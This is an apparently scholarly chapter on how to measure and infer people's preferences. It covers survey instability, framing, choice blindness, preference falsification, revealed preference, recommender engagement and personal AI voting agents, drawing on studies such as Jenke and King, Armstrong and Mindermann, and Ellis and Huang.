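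Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations. In their usual test, people choose between two imaginary political candidates, then between several similar pairs, and then between the first two again. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer within minutes, whereas random answers would give 50%. Rewriting four standard survey questions to remove known flaws made no significant difference. People with only two seconds to answer were no more consistent than chance, but beyond about ten seconds the share who changed their answer levelled off at 22%.

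Jenke and King think that people choose partly at random even when they have a preference. Someone who picks their preferred option with probability *p* will give two different answers, when asked twice, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If 23% of people change their answer, everybody could therefore be picking their preferred option 87% of the time. But Converse's account fits equally well. If 46% of people choose between the two options at random and the rest always give the same answer, half of the 46% will change their answer, which is also 23% of everyone. Asking a third time would not distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same pattern of agreement. Asking a fourth time would, because about 8% of people should split their answers two and two on Jenke and King's account, compared with 17% on Converse's.

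In one experiment, Jenke and King told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four offices. Anyone who wants the best chance of being right should pick A every time. Across eight experiments of this kind, about half the participants did not vote consistently. Missing preferences or badly worded questions don't easily explain this, though some participants may have split their votes deliberately, as an investor spreads money over several shares.

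In a vote, this randomness matters more when the majority is small. Suppose each member of the co-operative votes for the option they prefer 87% of the time. In a vote between two options, one that 60 of the 100 members prefer would win about 98% of the time, while one that 51 members prefer would win only 53% of the time. Asking each member three times and counting their most frequent answer would raise their accuracy from 87% to 95% if the slips are independent, but it would not help with members who have no opinion.

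People also answer simpler questions more consistently. In Jenke and King's surveys, almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question about where they stood on a seven-point scale of environmental regulation. Part of that difference arises because more answer categories give people more room to move. The answers of people who said they were very preoccupied with worries about money, health or family were 13 percentage points less stable than those of people who had nothing on their minds.

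Dropping inconsistent respondents can change the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. The less consistent raters were more permissive, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Some of those raters may have been careless, but others may have held a more permissive view that was then no longer counted.

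### Answers that depend on the question

When two bets are worth about the same on average, many people choose the safer one if they can have only one, but ask a higher price for the riskier one when selling them. For example, the safer bet might give a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lose $1, while the riskier one gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this *preference reversal* in 1971. Of 173 students in their first experiment, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

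The usual explanation is that the two tasks direct attention to different things. Someone naming a price starts from the $16 prize and does not lower it enough, while someone choosing between the bets looks mainly at the chance of winning. When a person's two answers conflict, one of them misstates which bet the person "really" prefers.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the result came from the way psychologists ran experiments. In 1979 they listed 13 possible explanations, one of which was the lack of real money, and designed a study to rule out as many as they could. People who chose the safer bet still put a higher price on the other one 56% of the time when the bets were not for real money, and 70% of the time when they were.

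Practice reduced preference reversals more than payment did. According to Collins and James (2015), Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, made reversals less frequent by combining incentives with repetition, feedback and markets. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals go in both directions about equally often, which looks more like random error than a bias towards large prizes. Few voters get that much practice, because a group seldom chooses between the same three projects twice.

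Wording can have a similar effect even when the task stays the same. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600. The certain option was chosen by 72% of students. A second version described the certain option as 400 people dying, which is the same outcome, and 22% chose it.

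Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such *framing* effects in the harm ratings by picking out pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing. When the same person rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

The order of questions matters too. In 1948, about 37% of Americans said they would let reporters from communist countries work in the United States when asked this first. The figure was 73% among people who had just said whether communist countries should admit American reporters. The earlier question presumably made them think of fairness.

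Random ordering keeps any single order from biasing the overall result, but each person's answer still depends on the order they saw. Framing has a better remedy. James Druckman reported in 2004 that framing effects shrank, and often disappeared, when people heard the opposing frame or discussed the problem with others who had seen that frame. A co-operative that describes a plan as keeping 90 of 100 jobs could also say that it cuts ten.

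### Promises that cost nothing

People tend to overstate how much they would pay for something when they do not have to pay. Researchers call the gap between the stated and actual amounts *hypothetical bias* and usually express it as a ratio. A ratio of 2 means that people say they would pay twice as much as they do pay.

An early meta-analysis by John List and Craig Gallet found that the values people stated in hypothetical questions averaged about 3 times those they revealed when real money was at stake. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, found a much smaller typical gap in 28 studies that used the same method to measure both. Kanya et al. (2019) obtained an average ratio of 3.2 from the raw results but 1.79 from a statistical model that pooled them. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, by Atozou, Tamini and colleagues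 (2020), is the broadest of the four, with 462 comparisons from 87 studies.

| Meta-analysis | Ratio of stated to real payment |
|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | Median 1.35 |
| Kanya et al. | Pooled estimate 1.79 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all results | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Atozou and colleagues, without correction techniques | Mean 2.52, median 1.58 |
| Atozou and colleagues, with correction techniques | Mean 1.42, median 1.08 |

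The means are much higher than the medians because a few studies found enormous gaps. The median is the better guide to an ordinary survey, but even a ratio of 1.41 can mislead a group. Suppose the co-operative's members each say they would give $120, or $12,000 in total, towards a project that costs $10,000. At that ratio, they would actually pay about $8,500. If everybody exaggerates by the same proportion for every project, the group can still compare projects correctly, but it may be wrong about whether to build any of them.

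The correction techniques include *cheap talk*, a script warning people that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, and a follow-up question about how certain they are, so that researchers can count only the confident answers. Another technique, *consequentiality*, means persuading people that their answers will affect a real decision. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, a meta-analysis by Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu found that consequentiality reduced the gap by 95%. The medians in the table also suggest that the techniques reduce the gap, but they come from different studies of different goods, so the techniques may not explain the whole difference. Researchers also disagree about whether the bias is worse for private or public goods. Three of the meta-analyses that Atozou and colleagues review found less of it for private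 goods, and one found more.

Hypothetical questions can also make people look less interested in money than they are. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) compared real and imagined decisions to share personal data with researchers. When the real payment rose from 5 to 50 cents, the share of people who agreed rose from 72% to 83%. Among people who only imagined the offers, it rose from 78% to 79%. No single correction factor would fix this, because the imagined decisions overstated willingness to share at 5 cents and understated it at 50 cents.

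### Answers that somebody else has changed

Experiments on *choice blindness*, the failure to object when somebody swaps one's choice for another, suggest that asking members of a voting system to confirm a record of their answers is a weak safeguard.

For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues stopped people in public places during Sweden's 2010 election campaign and asked how far they agreed with 12 statements that divided the left from the right. For 113 of them, the experimenter covered their answers by sleight of hand with a sheet of answers that supported the other side, then asked them to explain some of their "own" opinions. They corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, usually saying they had misread the question. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92% of people accepted a total that put them in the opposing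 camp.

| Study | People with altered answers | What the experimenters altered | Share not corrected or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, Sweden | 113 | Political opinions | 78% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, Argentina, in person | 56 | Political opinions | 60% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, Argentina, online | 2,472 | Political opinions | 55% |
| Wu | 50 | Choices between two AI-written answers | 91% |

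The Argentine figures come from *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017). In the street experiment, people caught about 14% of the changes to their weakest opinions and 40% of the changes to their strongest. The last row comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), whose participants had no earlier opinion about the texts they were comparing.

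Accepting a false answer did not always affect how people meant to vote. In Sweden, voting intentions moved an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a control group. Hall and colleagues report that 48% of participants were open to switching sides, but that figure includes 18% who were undecided at the start. Another 19% went from supporting one side to being undecided, and 10% changed sides. In Argentina, none of the people interviewed in person switched candidates. Online, 5% of those with altered answers switched, compared with 3.9% of the control group, but the difference was not significant.

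People may notice more than they admit. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments in which 64 people chose between photographs or faces while a camera recorded their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened more when they were shown a picture they had not chosen, whether or not they objected. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Many participants may have been too polite or too trusting to object. Wu points out that a system that stores only the answer keeps the wrong one whether people missed the error or noticed it and said nothing. A ballot that asked members to choose again, without showing their earlier choice, would be a better check than one that asked them to confirm it.

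### Saying what others want to hear

People may also know what they want and hide it, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*. In his theory, a person weighs the discomfort of hiding their view against the social penalties for dissenting openly, which shrink as more people speak up. Each person therefore has a threshold, the number of people they need to see dissent openly before they will do so too.

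Suppose all ten members of the co-operative's committee privately oppose the chair's plan. They vote by raising their hands and can watch one another.

| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents needed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Member 1 opposes the plan, but nobody else will be the second to oppose it, so it passes by nine votes to one. Suppose member 2 becomes slightly braver and needs to see only one opponent. Member 2 then joins member 1, which is enough for member 3 to join, then member 4, and so on until all ten oppose the plan. The vote has gone from nine to one in favor to unanimous opposition, though nobody's private opinion of the plan has changed. Kuran used this model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody, including the people who took part.

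A secret ballot would have shown ten opponents from the start. But secrecy has drawbacks when voters are accountable to others, as the Colorado legislators found, and people may not trust a promise of anonymity. A *list experiment* hides each person's answer even from the interviewer. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see a list of four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

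In early 2015 Timothy Frye and his colleagues used this method in Russia. About 86% of respondents said they supported Vladimir Putin when asked directly, while the list experiments gave an estimate of around 80%. That gap is typical. In 2020 Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed three decades of list experiments and found that the bias in direct questions was usually below ten percentage points.

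List experiments are also imprecise. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment of the same size has a margin of about 12 points, so it could easily miss a six-point gap. A co-operative with only 100 members could learn almost nothing from a list experiment.

Falsification also misleads the people who observe it. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied this among 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Months later, 16% of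 the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. Publishing the results of an anonymous poll before an open vote might likewise show the committee's members that more of their colleagues agree with them than they thought.

### Is there a preference to measure?

The committee members had preferences before anybody counted hands, and the show of hands measured them poorly. It is less clear what the students with the two bets preferred. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. Zaller and Feldman have a similar theory of political opinion, in which people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from the few they think of first. If so, the choice and the price are both genuine responses rather than mistakes.

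Plott drew the opposite conclusion. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis* of 1996, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are. Their first answers are impulsive, but their answers come closer to what they want as they gain experience. This theory fits both the decline of preference reversals with repetition and the effect of binding consequences on promises to pay.

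Repeating a survey question cannot show whether people have a lasting preference with some randomness or form a new judgment each time. Jenke and King acknowledge that the two would look the same in their data. A better test is to give people different starting points and let them practise. If they are discovering a preference, their valuations should converge.

In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. The students were still consistent about which products were worth more. In another experiment, people considered a high or a low sum and then named the payment they would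 need to listen to an unpleasant noise. The two groups still named different payments after hearing the noise repeatedly for real money.

Consistent answers after practice are therefore weak evidence that people have discovered what they want, since they may be sticking to an arbitrary starting point or copying each other. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions moved towards the prices bidders had just seen, even though those prices contained no information about what the item was worth to them.

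Choice blindness experiments offer evidence for both views. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues altered some of the answers 140 people had given about their opinions, and the participants corrected only half the changes. When they answered the questions again a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers. They seem to have based their later opinions partly on a mistaken belief about what they used to think. But Rieznik and colleagues found that people felt less confident about altered answers even when they didn't correct them, which would be odd if they had no earlier opinion to compare them with.

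Neither theory seems right for every question. A member may have wanted project A for years but have no view on whether B is better than C until the ballot arrives. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for answers that stay the same over time and across wordings, fit the person's related attitudes, and predict their behavior. An answer that fails these tests may still reflect something the person cares about, but it is weak evidence of a settled preference. The same applies to an instruction someone writes for a personal agent.

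In a British deliberative poll on crime in 1994, about 300 people spent a weekend reading balanced briefing papers and hearing from experts on several sides. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. The participants may have discovered what they had always wanted from a justice system, or the weekend may have given them a new opinion. The co-operative could investigate this by having two groups of members discuss the projects separately, with different but equally fair briefing papers. If both groups ranked A, B and C similarly, the members would have some reason to think they had found out what they wanted. If the rankings differed, the choice of project would depend partly on who wrote the papers.

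## Do people's choices show what they want better than their words?

If people's answers shift with the wording of a question and with what they have just read, a designer might prefer to ignore what people say and watch what they do. Economists have long favoured this approach. Unlike answering a survey, buying something means giving up whatever else the money could have bought. But choices can be mistakes, and an observer often cannot tell which ones are.

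### From purchases to preferences

In 1938, Samuelson proposed comparing what a shopper buys with what the same money could have bought. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each week on bread and cheese.

| Week | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 bread, 4 cheese | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 bread, 2 cheese | 10 | 8 |

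In week 1 the shopper could have bought week 2's basket and had 2 left to spend on more food, so the purchase reveals a preference for the first basket. In week 2 the first basket was cheaper, but the shopper bought the second. No fixed preference fits both purchases, with one exception. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could have bought anything. The test therefore has to assume that people always want more of something.

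Contradictions can also form longer loops, like the stamp collector's preferences among three stamps. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* forbids loops of any length if at least one of the preferences in them is strict. Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better will obey it. Conversely, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a record of purchases contains no such loop, some utility function of this kind would have produced those purchases.

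Afriat's theorem also gives a way to run the test on a computer. For each week, the program looks for a number *u*, the utility of the basket, and a positive number λ, the utility of a little extra money. One basket may be better than another only by as much as its extra cost justifies. For the shopper above, this requires

*u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + λ₁(8 − 10) and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + λ₂(8 − 10).

The first condition puts basket 2 below basket 1, and the second puts basket 1 below basket 2, so no numbers work.

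Economists often measure the size of a failure with the *critical cost efficiency index*, which is 1 for a consistent record. The shopper's index is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears only if we allow the shopper to waste up to 20% of each week's money. A trader could collect that 20% by buying each basket in the week when it costs 8 and selling it to the shopper in the week when it costs 10, which is a version of the money pump. But the shopper may not have made a mistake. Guests who dislike cheese might have come to stay in week 2, and the test doesn't distinguish a change of circumstances from a mistake.

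### What a consistent record proves

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the shopper had divided the money at random each week, the two purchases would have contradicted each other only one time in nine. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) shows that the test gets weaker as the number of goods grows. In its example with two purchases, 82% of all possible choices pass when there are two goods, and about 95% pass when there are three. For a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. Shoppers contradict themselves only if they lean heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap at another time, and somebody who spreads money at random over hundreds of goods almost never does that. Nearly everybody would therefore look rational if tested on a supermarket's full records.

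Consistency in one kind of decision is also a poor predictor of consistency in another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had two years of records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases, and asked the same customers to make 22 decisions about dividing tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out.

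| | Token decisions | Meat and vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with no contradictions | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Customers clearly more consistent than random reshufflings of their own choices | 77% | 23% |

The average scores in the two settings were nearly the same, but a customer's score in one did not predict their score in the other. In a separate experiment, 302 people made decisions about risk, sharing money with a stranger and buying food. Their scores on these tasks were correlated, but only at 0.25 to 0.41. A networked governance system could not treat a consistent shopping record as evidence that someone votes carefully.

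### Choices with noise

Afriat's test counts a single slip as a contradiction. *Random-utility* models are more forgiving. They assume that people usually choose the option they prefer, and that they slip more often when two options are close. The best-known version is the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which gives the probability that a person chooses A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*_A − *u*_B)))

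If a member's utility is 2 for A and 1 for B, the difference is 1 and the member picks A about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% if the difference is 2 and falls to 50% if there is no difference. The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in utility from the member's choices. If a member picks A over B in 75 choices out of 100, the odds of picking A are 3 to 1, and the difference in utility is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

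The formula implies that odds multiply, so an observer can check whether it fits. If a member picks A over B three times out of four, and B over C just as often, they should pick A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

The formula has two limitations. It measures how much people care relative to how random their own choices are. This is why Alipour and Goyal's result, based on a version of the formula, requires every voter to be equally accurate. The formula also treats mistakes as random. Someone who keeps paying for an unused gym because the cancellation form is tedious makes the same mistake every month, and the formula would count those payments as a strong liking for the gym.

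### One record, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no program can separate preferences from mistakes by watching behaviour alone. They divide a person into a goal and a *planner*, which turns the goal into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, such as a member of the co-operative campaigning and voting for project A at every opportunity.

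| Goal | Planner | What the member does |
|---|---|---|
| Get A built | Always takes the best action for the goal | Supports A |
| Stop A | Always takes the worst action for the goal | Supports A |
| None | Follows a fixed routine | Supports A |

All three explanations fit everything the member has done and lead to the same predictions about future actions, so watching the member for longer won't help. Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner. An assistant that settled on the second explanation would work to stop A. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its actions would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some goal that fits the member's behaviour.

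Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that simplicity does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any full explanation of the member must contain enough information to generate the member's behaviour. A program with that information needs only a few more lines to add "this routine serves no goal" or "the goal is to do exactly this", so these empty explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few lines, so a sensible account of the member is about as simple as its exact opposite.

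A realistic account is probably longer than the empty ones, because it must specify how strong each of the person's biases is. This is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that even one person's view of it changes over time. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic account is short.

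Critics object that similar reasoning would suggest physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from initial conditions, yet looking for simple laws has worked very well. A defender can answer that two theories with identical predictions are equally useful to a physicist, whereas an assistant that mistakes a person's goal for its opposite will do harm. Other critics doubt that people have a single goal to discover.

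The argument matters less for a program that only predicts how a member would vote, because all three explanations give the same prediction. It matters when the program must correct the member's mistakes or pursue the member's aims by means the member has never used.

Breaking the tie requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which observation cannot supply. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is. The most common assumption is that people are roughly rational and make random errors, which rules out the member who fails at everything. Some researchers instead assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate their strength together with the person's preferences. People must share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when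 that person is acting against it.

It is unclear how many assumptions a program would need. If biases resemble one another, it might learn to recognise them from a few labelled examples. It would need many more examples if some biases, perhaps including racial prejudice, look more like preferences than like other biases.

### When people keep choosing what they regret

Online platforms infer what users want mainly from what they click on and how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have eaten the chips on impulse and not want more, in which case the host has made the same mistake as the smart pantry, which treated its owner's snacking as a preference. Refilling a bowl of salad would be fine, because people are less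 likely to eat salad on impulse.

Their model splits each user in two. A reflective self gets value from each item, such as a post or video, until it has had enough. An impulsive self finds some items irresistible, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item whatever the reflective self wants. Let *v* be the average value of an item and *W* the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*, and the impulsive self takes over with probability *p*. Then

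expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term on each line covers the period when the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the period when the user would like to stop but doesn't. The reflective self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected net value is negative. In one example, *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9.

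| Pull on the impulsive self (*p*) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

A platform that tracked only the number of items viewed would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. Better content could also produce the same item counts. If *p* were 0 and the reflective self stayed interested for 14 items on average, the user would view as many items as in the third row but get a net value of 7 instead of 1. The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, and it fails only because it mistakes time spent for satisfaction. If content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, use and satisfaction can rise together for a while before they diverge.

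The model itself depends on a value judgment, because it treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones and gives no weight to impulsive enjoyment. Someone who considers an evening of silly videos well spent could reject that judgment.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets picked by the algorithm, which predicted what the user would engage with, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets, shown in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.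 By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents | +0.24 |
| User's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |

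Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, which suggests that they preferred its selection. But when asked, users barely preferred it overall, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than those they would have seen without it.

Ranking tweets by users' answers had a drawback too. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about 20 tweets for each user by how much the user said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because users had rejected tweets from their opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing users more of their own side, but it relied on the researchers' judgment that hostility is bad as well as on the users'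 wishes.

The experiment can't show what a platform could achieve by ranking everything this way, because there were so few tweets to choose from and half of them had already been picked for engagement. Surveys also have their own errors, and users may have wanted to seem less fond of quarrels than they are.

### Thirteen choices or a page of instructions

A member who wants a personal agent can teach it by showing it past choices or by writing instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, such as a guaranteed sum or an 80% chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their own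 choices as they did. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the agents. Their bonus depended on one of the new decisions, made either by the participant or by an agent, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. One received a participant's 13 choices and the other received the written instructions.

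| Information about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of an AI agent | 75% |

The three-point advantage for choices over instructions is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. An agent could achieve 65% with no information. Instructions added six points to that and choices added nine, which makes the gap look larger.

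Two choices did as well as a participant's full instructions when the choices were between closely matched lotteries, or came from pairs designed to reveal departures from expected utility theory. For instance, many people prefer a certain prize to a larger, risky one, but switch to the larger prize when the chances of both shrink by the same factor, which the theory does not allow. Choices were less informative when one lottery was plainly better, because nearly everybody made the same choice.

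Participants who showed more of these departures were harder to predict, especially from their written instructions. Each additional departure lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices. The two agents did about equally well for participants who showed none. Ellis and Huang suggest that unusual attitudes to risk are more complicated, so people find them harder to describe but can still act on them.

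The AI-written instructions support this explanation. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own, and predicted new choices about as well as the original choices did. Words can evidently convey the information, although here the AI had to extract it from choices first.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the rest saw no difference. Participants could also pick which agent would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. With only about 200 people in that comparison, the true rate could be roughly 49% to 63%, so people may have a little insight into which method suits them. Most were trying to pick well, since 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other.

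The experiment favours choices in one respect, because it scores both agents against more choices of the same kind. Suppose a participant had written, "I take too many risks, so be more careful than I would be." An agent that did as asked would have received a low score.

### From lotteries to politics

Choices between lotteries are a poor guide to political preferences. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, participants knew all the prizes and probabilities, and the money went only to them. But members of the co-operative have to guess the results of A, B and C, and many of them care about the effects on other people. Stanford's textbook chapter calls preferences about what others receive "nosy", and nobody can reveal a nosy preference by choosing a lottery that pays only themselves. A member's attitude to risk might help an agent predict whether they would favour a safe project over a speculative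 one, but not whether they would prefer a playground to a car park.

An agent that uses everyday behaviour to infer how its user would vote can get it wrong, even when the behaviour and the vote concern the same subject. Somebody may drive to work every day and vote for a tax on driving. These choices are consistent, because leaving one car at home would not clear the roads, but taxing every driver might.

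Past votes are more relevant, but they may not show what voters want. A single ballot among thousands seldom changes the result, so a voter loses almost nothing by choosing carelessly. Voters may also have voted strategically. An agent that studied the ballots of the eight A supporters who put B first in the run-off would wrongly conclude that they liked B best.

### Using both kinds of evidence

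The simplest way to combine choices and statements is to treat each as fallible evidence and multiply the odds. Suppose a member's past choices make it 80% likely that they prefer B to C, or odds of 4 to 1. The member says they prefer C, and statements of this kind are right 70% of the time, so the odds for B from the statement are 3 to 7. The product is 12 to 7, or a 63% chance that the member prefers B. The calculation assumes that the two sources err independently. It also requires an estimate of how often statements are right, and nobody can make that estimate without first deciding what counts as a person's true preference, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

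When people's choices and words disagree, the difference can help locate a bias. A craving affects what people eat more than what they later say they approve of, while a wish to look good mostly affects what they say. An aim that appears in both their actions and their statements is less likely to come from either bias. Comparing the two still fails when one influence distorts both, as when someone copies a friend's habits and opinions.

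Platforms usually have plenty of data on users' behaviour and very few statements from users about what they want. Milli and colleagues describe earlier research on a method that uses engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. Another method measures whether users come back rather than how long they stay. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the reflective self decides whether to visit, but people can also return out of habit.

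Ellis and Huang's results suggest that a personal AI agent could draft a description of its user's preferences from past choices and let the user correct it. The agent would have to keep the description up to date. It should also check the draft by asking the user new questions, because people in the choice blindness experiments accepted most of the false answers they were shown.

Designers also need to decide whether choices or instructions take priority when they conflict. Otherwise, the result will depend on which model they happen to use. Ellis and Huang gave agents a participant's choices and instructions, and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

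Choices deserve more weight when a person has made many similar ones, lives with the results and would struggle to explain the preference, as with attitudes to risk. Statements deserve more weight when the decision is new or mainly affects other people, or when the person wants to change the habits that their past choices reflect. If a member puts B first on a survey but spends every free weekend fundraising for A, either could be the better guide. The fundraising takes real effort and is for a project on the ballot, so it is much better evidence than a click. But the member may only be helping a friend who proposed A, so an agent should ask about that before it votes.

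## How can an automated agent learn one person's preferences and keep track of them?

An agent that votes for its user has to ask enough questions to avoid supporting things the user opposes, but not so many that it saves the user very little work. Economists study relationships like this as *principal–agent problems*, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, who has different knowledge and may have different goals. A member of the co-operative who uses a personal agent is a principal. The agent has to estimate preferences it cannot see, notice when they change, and decide when a question is worth the member's time. The member has to monitor the agent without checking every vote, because checking them all would take about as much work as voting in person.

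Economists worry about human agents' motives as well as their knowledge. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that software is different because it has no desires of its own. In their view, an artificial agent goes wrong only because it doesn't know what the person it acts for wants, and if we could write that down exactly, we could program it in.

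### Assistance games

One way to learn what people want is to watch them and look for the goal that best explains their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this method. First, a robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself, when its goal should be for the person to have coffee. Making the person's satisfaction the robot's goal from the start easily fixes this. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were watching. Good teachers are less efficient because they explain each step, point out where the spare coffee is, and let the learner make a bad cup.

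One approach is a game in which a person and an agent receive the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it. Researchers now call this an *assistance game*.

| Symbol | Meaning | For a voting agent |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Possible states of the world | Open proposals and votes so far |
| *A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ | Actions open to the person and the agent | Answering or correcting; asking or voting |
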